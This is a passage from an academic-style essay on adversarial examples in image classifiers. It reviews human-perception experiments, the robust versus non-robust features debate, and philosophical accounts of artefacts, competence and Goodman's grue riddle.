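After the same correction for guessing, the 56% average in Experiment 4 means that the perturbation decided about 12% of the answers. In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, the corresponding figure for adversarially trained networks is at least 55%. The real difference is probably larger, because a perturbation needs a much stronger influence to change what people call a picture than to sway their choice between two near-identical copies.

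This pattern fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, since an attack on an adversarially trained network has to change more robust features, which people tend to use too. But whether a feature counts as robust depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. The network had learned to resist perturbations of length 3, and the attack used perturbations ten times as long.

People were also less sensitive than the networks, needing perturbations about twice as strong to make as many errors as a second network of the same robust type. More adversarial training did not always make the perturbations more effective on people. Perturbations from networks trained with a budget of 10 disrupted human answers less than perturbations of the same length from networks trained with a budget of 3.

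### When the picture itself has changed

Gaziv and colleagues describe these effects as unexpected weaknesses in human vision. But if most people say that an altered picture shows a crab, perhaps it now shows a crab. A perturbation of length 30 is nearly a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130. For such pictures, it is hard to defend the usual rule that an attacked image keeps its original label.

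The rule can fail even at the perturbation size researchers usually use. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best adversarially trained network at a max norm of 8/255. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the originals, and their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions. Using these answers and a fourth set from GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled object.

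For 39% of these images (about 280, or 3% of the full test set of 10,000), most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. Some of the others were merely unclear. There were very few judges, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so altering a few pixels can change much of an object's appearance. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* gives an informal example with the same perturbation budget.

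The 2025 note describes a lecture audience who saw adversarial images alongside a short list of possible classes and agreed with the attacker's label.

### Teaching people with perturbations

An attack can also be reversed to push a picture towards its correct class. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) did this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People saw each animal picture for 17 milliseconds and chose from 16 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on pictures altered by a Euclidean length of 20, or about 13 brightness levels per value. Ordinary photo-enhancement tools changed the pictures more but did not help.

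In a second set of experiments, people had up to ten seconds per picture and learned unfamiliar classes, such as four similar species of moth. Some trained on enhanced pictures, with the enhancement starting at a Euclidean budget of 8 and shrinking to zero before training ended. Everyone then took a test on unaltered pictures. On the moths, the group trained on enhanced pictures scored 58%, compared with 47% for a control group and 25% for guessing. On skin lesions, the two groups scored 45% and 38%.

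The design resembles the relabelled-set experiments, with people in place of the second network. People trained on perturbed pictures and did better on unperturbed ones, so the perturbations must have drawn attention to something that real moths have. The enhanced pictures of one species, for example, had larger wing spots. But these pictures kept their correct labels, unlike the relabelled sets, so people could have learned from the visible moth alone. The order of training also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the enhanced pictures instead of starting with the strongest enhancement, the moth score was 53% and the benefit for skin lesions almost disappeared.

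### Where robust networks and people still disagree

A perturbation that works on both people and a network shows that they share some features, but they may still place the boundary between two classes differently. To look for such differences, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained networks confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes with no time limit.

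The four networks matched individual people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to make them disagree with another network. The majority answer among other people matched those individual answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten viewers agreed on.

The four networks had to average about 50% agreement with people, because each picture set two of them against each other and a person always agreed with exactly one. One network could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks that scored higher for robustness did not agree with people more often.

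These results are compatible with the strong effects that Gaziv and colleagues found. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs, and the generated pictures can lie far outside that range. The two studies also used networks trained with different norms. Reznik and colleagues tested networks trained against max-norm attacks of 4/255, and Gaziv and colleagues had found that pictures made with max-norm networks changed human answers much less than those made with networks trained in the Euclidean norm.

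## What the evidence says about machine perception

Some people conclude from adversarial examples that networks do not perceive objects at all. Others think that networks perceive something real that people miss. Still others think that people and networks see in partly the same way.

### Errors that people do not make

The oldest of these arguments starts from how strange the errors look:

1. A small perturbation changes a network's name for an object but not a person's.
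2. Two systems that answer so differently must differ in what they know about objects.
3. Anything that perceives objects must recognise them about as reliably as people do.
4. So networks do not perceive objects.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that humans and machines can give different answers without differing in what they know. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when someone tests it. English speakers who get lost in a long, convoluted sentence still know English grammar; they get lost because they run out of working memory. Infants seem to expect objects to fall, since they stare longer at a puppet-show object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. They probably drop their toys because they can't control their hands well, not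 because they know nothing about gravity.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

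Firestone finds similar obstacles to comparing people with networks. A network receives exact pixel values, while people see the picture through a screen and their eyes. Some perturbations are smaller than one brightness level, so an ordinary screen doesn't display them. A classifier also has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can describe an image as a strange pattern.

The choice of test images can favour either people or networks. When researchers cropped photographs into smaller and smaller patches, people's accuracy dropped sharply at a critical size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers concluded that only people recognise objects by indivisible parts, but they had selected the patches in experiments on people. When another team selected patches using a network, the network's accuracy dropped sharply too. That team's later paper, *Five points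 to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), warns that a human point of reference can distort how researchers interpret such results. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models, and *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites evidence that the extra demands of a test can hide what a model can do.

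These obstacles explain only part of the difference between people and networks on adversarial images, and Firestone accepts that they need not explain every case. A screen can display a change of two brightness levels, yet Veerabadran and colleagues' perturbations, when limited to that size, still influenced a network far more than people. Firestone also credited a simulated retina with producing perturbations that affect people, but later experiments did not clearly support this.

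The competence defence holds only if a network that labels a perturbed picture of a dog "cat" still recognises the dog internally. AlexNet offers a hint of this, because its first layers change little under attack. But early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges, so they may preserve the information needed to recognise the dog even if the network never recognised it. One could test this by training a simple classifier on each layer of an attacked network and finding the last layer from which it can still identify the dog.

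Demanding human reliability of a machine can easily mean comparing it with an idealised person, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. People do misname objects, especially after a brief look. But ordinary networks fail on nearly every image under a standard attack, which is far more often than people err on any realistic account.

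Firestone's own example of a deep difference between human and machine perception comes from same-different tasks, not adversarial examples. Nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network learned nothing useful from a million. People and the network had the same two possible answers, and the shapes were easy to see. Still, the conclusion covers only the networks tested. Earlier researchers had thought this kind of visual reasoning required feedback connections, but Funke and colleagues found that it might not.

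In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) thinks networks develop proxies that fall short of full concepts but function like them in some tasks and fail in others. A person's concept of a dog connects to legs, fur and ears, combines with other concepts, and changes with experience. On Boge's view, a network can detect dogs in ordinary photographs, and adversarial images show the limits of that ability. The evidence supports this view better than the stronger claim that networks do not perceive objects.

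### Patterns that people miss

The relabelling experiments have encouraged almost the opposite argument:

1. Adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict the label in ordinary photographs.
2. A pattern that predicts the label is a real property of the objects in the photographs.
3. People do not detect these patterns.
4. So a network that calls a perturbed dog a cat has perceived something real that people miss.

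Many perturbations contain predictive patterns, but Nakkiran made some that apparently contain none. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that hastily written programs would be unlikely to share the same bug, so errors shared between networks are some evidence of real patterns in the data. However, networks that learn by the same method from similar photographs are less independent than separately written programs, so they are more likely to share a flaw.

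A non-robust feature is fragile, but people may still be able to see it. The faint texture of a cat's whiskers, which people can recognize, might be one such feature.

Even if the perturbation contains real evidence of a cat, the network's answer is still wrong, because someone added that evidence to a photograph of a dog.

### Artefacts

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) disputes the remaining premise, that a predictive pattern must be a real property of the objects. Researchers had treated non-robust features as either random noise or real patterns in the data. Buckner adds a third category, artefacts, which are predictable patterns that arise when a detector interacts with the world.

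A lens flare is an artefact that shows where a light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends on the camera's lens as well as the light. The Doppler effect is another artefact. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might think the horn itself had changed. Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather forecasters do.

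Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds a case from human vision. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one particular forest on sunny days, probably because of the flickering light. The jagged pattern of the migraine perfectly predicted that Buckner was in the forest, even though the pattern was not part of the forest.

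Buckner's most technical example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which appears when engineers approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from −1 to 1 at $x=0$ and back again half a cycle later, the sum of the first $n$ waves is

$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

Just after the jump, this sum rises too high. With five waves it peaks at 1.18, 18 degrees past the jump. With 125 waves the peak is still 1.18, but only 0.7 degrees past the jump. The overshoot shows very well where the signal jumps but is a bad guide to the signal's value there. In a heart recording, it might help a doctor pick out the phases of each beat, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

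Early neural image generators left faint checkerboard artefacts in their pictures. Researchers traced these to how the step size of one of the network's operations interacted with the data, and could then reduce them. Buckner thinks classifiers may contain similar artefacts that help them predict labels.

Superposition could be one source of adversarial examples, because falsely detecting a cat from traces of wheels and bricks depends on both the picture and the network. If wheels and bricks were also more common in pictures of cats, the false detection would help predict the label.

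### Green and grue

Deciding which predictive patterns to trust is an old problem in the philosophy of science. Buckner compares it to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time $t$ and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and because $t$ has not arrived, every one also fits the definition of grue. The same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds will be blue after $t$. Goodman asked what justifies everyone's expectation that they will still be green.

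Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a time, but green would seem artificial to someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before $t$ and green afterwards). That person would have to define green as "grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that people prefer green only because they are used to it.

Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, replied that evolution has shaped which similarities people notice. Noticing that green things are alike helped their ancestors survive, which is some reason to trust the habit. But Quine also expected mature sciences to replace these inherited similarities with ones that work better. Buckner argues that non-robust features could be among the replacements, so a pattern that people fail to notice may still be a good guide.

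Goodman's riddle also shows why accuracy on ordinary test images is not enough. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, just as every emerald examined so far was examined before $t$. A pattern can predict the label perfectly on images from that source and fail on others. For instance, non-robust features helped Mouton and colleagues' ordinary network on clean tissue images but apparently failed on degraded ones.

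### When to trust a pattern nobody understands

Buckner's main scientific example is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. When the AI system AlphaFold first entered an international prediction contest, it beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later research suggested that networks may succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole chain. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints resemble non-robust features, since they are useful, complex and hard for people to understand.

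Whether biologists should rely on such fingerprints depends, for Buckner, on where they come from and what the biologists want to do. Buckner suggests several ways to find out:

- **Classify the features and trace their origins.** Goh's mixtures of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless part are not worth keeping, because the useful part predicts just as well alone. Sums of many weak signals may be. (Buckner describes these sums as robust, although Goh offered them as examples of non-robust features.)
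- **Compare different methods.** Sociologists often ask the same question in several ways because they fully trust none of them. A pattern that many kinds of network find is less likely to be an artefact of one.
- **Intervene.** Migraine medicine does not change the forest. If changing a fingerprint changes how a protein folds, the fingerprint is more than an artefact. Buckner admits that this test may be too strict for some sciences.

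Comparing methods does not reliably separate real patterns from artefacts. Networks that share a component may all produce the same artefact, and researchers do not know which components to vary until they know what causes it. A real pattern may also be detectable by only one kind of detector. For example, many birds have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most people, with three, cannot, and asking more people would not reveal them. Non-robust features are less useful to networks trained without labels, but that alone does not show that they are artefacts.

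To intervene on photographs, researchers would change the scene or the equipment, for example by photographing the same cats and dogs with several cameras. If a predictive pattern changed with the camera and not with the animal, it would be an artefact of how the images were collected.

### Replies to Buckner

Boge shares Buckner's concern about patterns that people cannot understand, but is more hesitant to say that networks have concepts. Boge's term "Actually Smart Hans" comes from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The term describes a network that succeeds through sound cues that nobody has the concepts to understand, whereas a Clever Hans network succeeds through cues that fail on new data.

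The success of AlphaFold2 suggests that scientists can trust a network's predictions before they have a theory of artefacts. Boge notes that in 2020 it predicted about two-thirds of the test structures to within the accuracy of experiments. Biologists could check the predictions without knowing which patterns the network had used. Such checks are weaker for proteins unlike any whose structure is known, so Buckner's advice matters more for those proteins.

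Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning cannot draw conclusions from data without concepts or theory to start from. This counts against Buckner's suggestion that networks give science a starting point less constrained by human evolution. People chose the photographs in ImageNet, divided them into classes and wrote the labels. A network trained on ImageNet may find patterns that people cannot see, but it finds them while being trained to reproduce distinctions that people have already drawn.

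Another difficulty is that Buckner's category depends on people's purposes. Buckner gives the example of J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film, which contains 721 lens flares by one fan's count. Abrams wanted them there, so Buckner says they are not artefacts. If that is right, nobody can say whether a predictive pattern is an artefact without first saying what it is for. Any pattern that works is good enough for sorting photographs from one collection, but someone who wants to learn about cats has to know whether the pattern comes from the cats.

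### Perturbations that influence people

The experiments on human observers suggest another conclusion:

1. Perturbations made for networks push people's answers towards the same class.
2. People respond to the same features of the perturbation as the networks do.
3. Systems that respond to the same features perceive in similar ways.
4. So human and machine perception share a basis.

The first premise holds for only some perturbations. The perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with one ordinary network had almost no effect on the names people gave the images, even when the changes were allowed to be large. The argument also conflicts with the claim that networks perceive something people miss, since people cannot respond to a pattern they miss.

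Ilyas and colleagues, who proposed non-robust features, say in an essay accompanying their paper that they expect people to rely only on robust ones. Their reason is that they allow only perturbations that leave people's answers unchanged. That doesn't quite follow, since a perturbation can influence people without changing their answers.

The human experiments used different perturbations from the relabelling experiments:

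| | Relabelled sets | Brief viewing | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks attacked | One | Ten | Six |
| The perturbation also has to survive | Nothing | Blur that imitates the retina | Rotation, shrinking and shifting |
| Change to each pixel value, in brightness levels | About 2, if spread evenly | At most 32 | At most 2 to 16 |
| Excludes help from robust features | Yes, with the fixed rule | No | No |

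Each difference could make a perturbation easier for people to use. Attacking several networks favours patterns that many systems detect, blur removes fine detail, and a higher limit on the perturbation's size leaves more room to change edges and textures. Firestone noticed the same tendency and suggested that people may be more sensitive to more general attacks.

A perturbation can influence people even if they don't use the feature that fools the network. The classifier described earlier gives a coarse shape a weight of 1 and a faint texture a weight of 40, so the best attack of length 0.2 changes the texture by almost 0.2 and the shape by only 0.005. Two copies of a picture pushed in opposite directions therefore differ in shape by 0.01. If a person who sees only the shape compares the copies with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.2, they will choose the one the attacker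 intended 52% of the time.

Veerabadran and colleagues found the same figure when they changed each pixel by at most two brightness levels. A result slightly above chance is clearly possible without any shared non-robust feature, but the match between the figures is not evidence about real viewers, because the size of the error is arbitrary.

The premise that similar responses imply similar perception is also weak, because very different processes can use the same edge in an image. Perturbations made for a neural network also reduced the accuracy of Hsain and colleagues' classifiers, which only counted edge directions in small blocks of the image. Few people would say that such classifiers perceive as people do.

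### An experiment that would connect the evidence

To find out whether people use the non-robust features of the relabelling experiments, researchers would need to test people and networks on the same perturbations. They could attack an ordinary network while requiring that the outputs of several adversarially trained networks stay the same. This should remove most of the robust evidence for the target class. They would then use the images in two ways:

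- **Train a new network on them, relabelled by the fixed rule.** If it recognises ordinary photographs, the perturbations contain useful, non-robust features.
- **Show people pairs of them side by side.** Two copies of one picture would be pushed towards different classes, and people would answer a question about each class.

If the new network learned and people still chose the intended copy more often than chance, people would probably be using some of the same features as the network. If the network learned but people chose at random, the earlier effects on people probably came from robust features. The test would be imperfect because adversarially trained networks only roughly represent what people can see.

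A bolder experiment would teach people unfamiliar classes, such as species of moth, using perturbed pictures with labels shifted by the fixed rule. People who used only the visible moth would learn the wrong names. Anyone who then named the moths in unaltered pictures correctly more often than chance would have learned from the perturbations.

No one appears to have run either experiment. Talbot and colleagues' lessons with moths come closest, but they used correct labels and an adversarially trained network.

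### Whose notion of similarity

In all of these arguments, the network's answer is either a mistake or an insight. Ilyas and colleagues question that choice with a story about a planet called Erm. Its inhabitants, the Nets, can see only 32-by-32-pixel pictures from a collection called See-Far, a pun on CIFAR. Their social rank depends on how well they sort these pictures into ten categories that mean nothing to them. Over time they have named the most useful patterns, such as the "toogit", which indicates category 1, and the "gab", which indicates category 4.

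One day some Nets find a human research paper with a figure showing a picture from category 2, a gab, and the sum of the two. According to the paper, the sum still belongs to category 2. To the Nets it looks exactly like a 4, and they wonder what other useful patterns humans cannot see.

An image and its adversarial version look nearly identical to people because people don't notice some of the features that neural networks use to classify images, and the two versions differ greatly in those features. Nothing in the images or their labels shows that the human view of which changes are small is the right one.

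The example with a shape and a texture shows that a network's answer can even be the best one available. After an attack of length 0.2, a typical positive image has a shape value of about 1 and a texture value of about −0.1. If the two classes are equally common, the odds are about 400 to 1 that an unaltered image with these values belongs to the negative class. "Negative" is therefore an excellent guess for images from the data distribution. It is wrong here only because an attacker altered the image, and the training data include no altered images.

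But the story assumes that gabs predict category 4. A Net that reacted to gabs because of a quirk in its upbringing would have a bug. The reaction wouldn't help it classify new See-Far pictures, and the other Nets, too, would call its answer a mistake.

The story also leaves out what the labels refer to. See-Far's categories mean nothing to the Nets, but "dog" refers to an animal that was in front of a camera. People set the task of naming that animal, so a network that answers "cat" gets the task wrong, however sensible its guess. Buckner says that there is usually no fact about what an artificial image really shows. That seems right for patterns generated from scratch, but not for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, which still shows a dog.

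### Explanations people can understand

Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as networks use non-robust features, no explanation of a network's answers can be both fully faithful to the network and fully meaningful to people. Some methods, for example, explain an answer by highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced it. If a network calls a picture a cat partly because of non-robust features, highlighting those features is faithful to the network but means little to people. Leaving them out and highlighting the ears may look sensible, but it misrepresents how the network reached its answer. Better explanation methods would not solve this problem, so researchers would have to change how they train the networks.

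People can sometimes understand a feature they cannot see. For example, a biologist can measure a bird's plumage with an instrument and explain a female's choice of mate by a colour contrast that is invisible to humans. Similarly, researchers might describe a non-robust feature by what causes it and when it fails. Engstrom and colleagues mention that commenters on their work had already made some of these features visible. If many of them are fragile parts of familiar patterns, such as whiskers, they may not be very hard to explain.

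Buckner adds that being easy to grasp is only one quality of a good explanation. Others include precision, factual accuracy, fit with existing theory, and holding true when background conditions change. A scientist might accept an explanation that is hard to grasp if it does well on the other qualities. Non-robust features may be precise, but the results on degraded medical images suggest that they often stop working when conditions change.

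Adversarial training may not be enough to prevent misleading explanations either. It makes a network rely more on features that people can see, so the network's explanations should look more sensible. But on the pictures Reznik and colleagues generated, robust networks still agreed with people less often than people agreed with one another, so an explanation that highlights a lion's mane could mislead people who assume the network uses the mane as they do.
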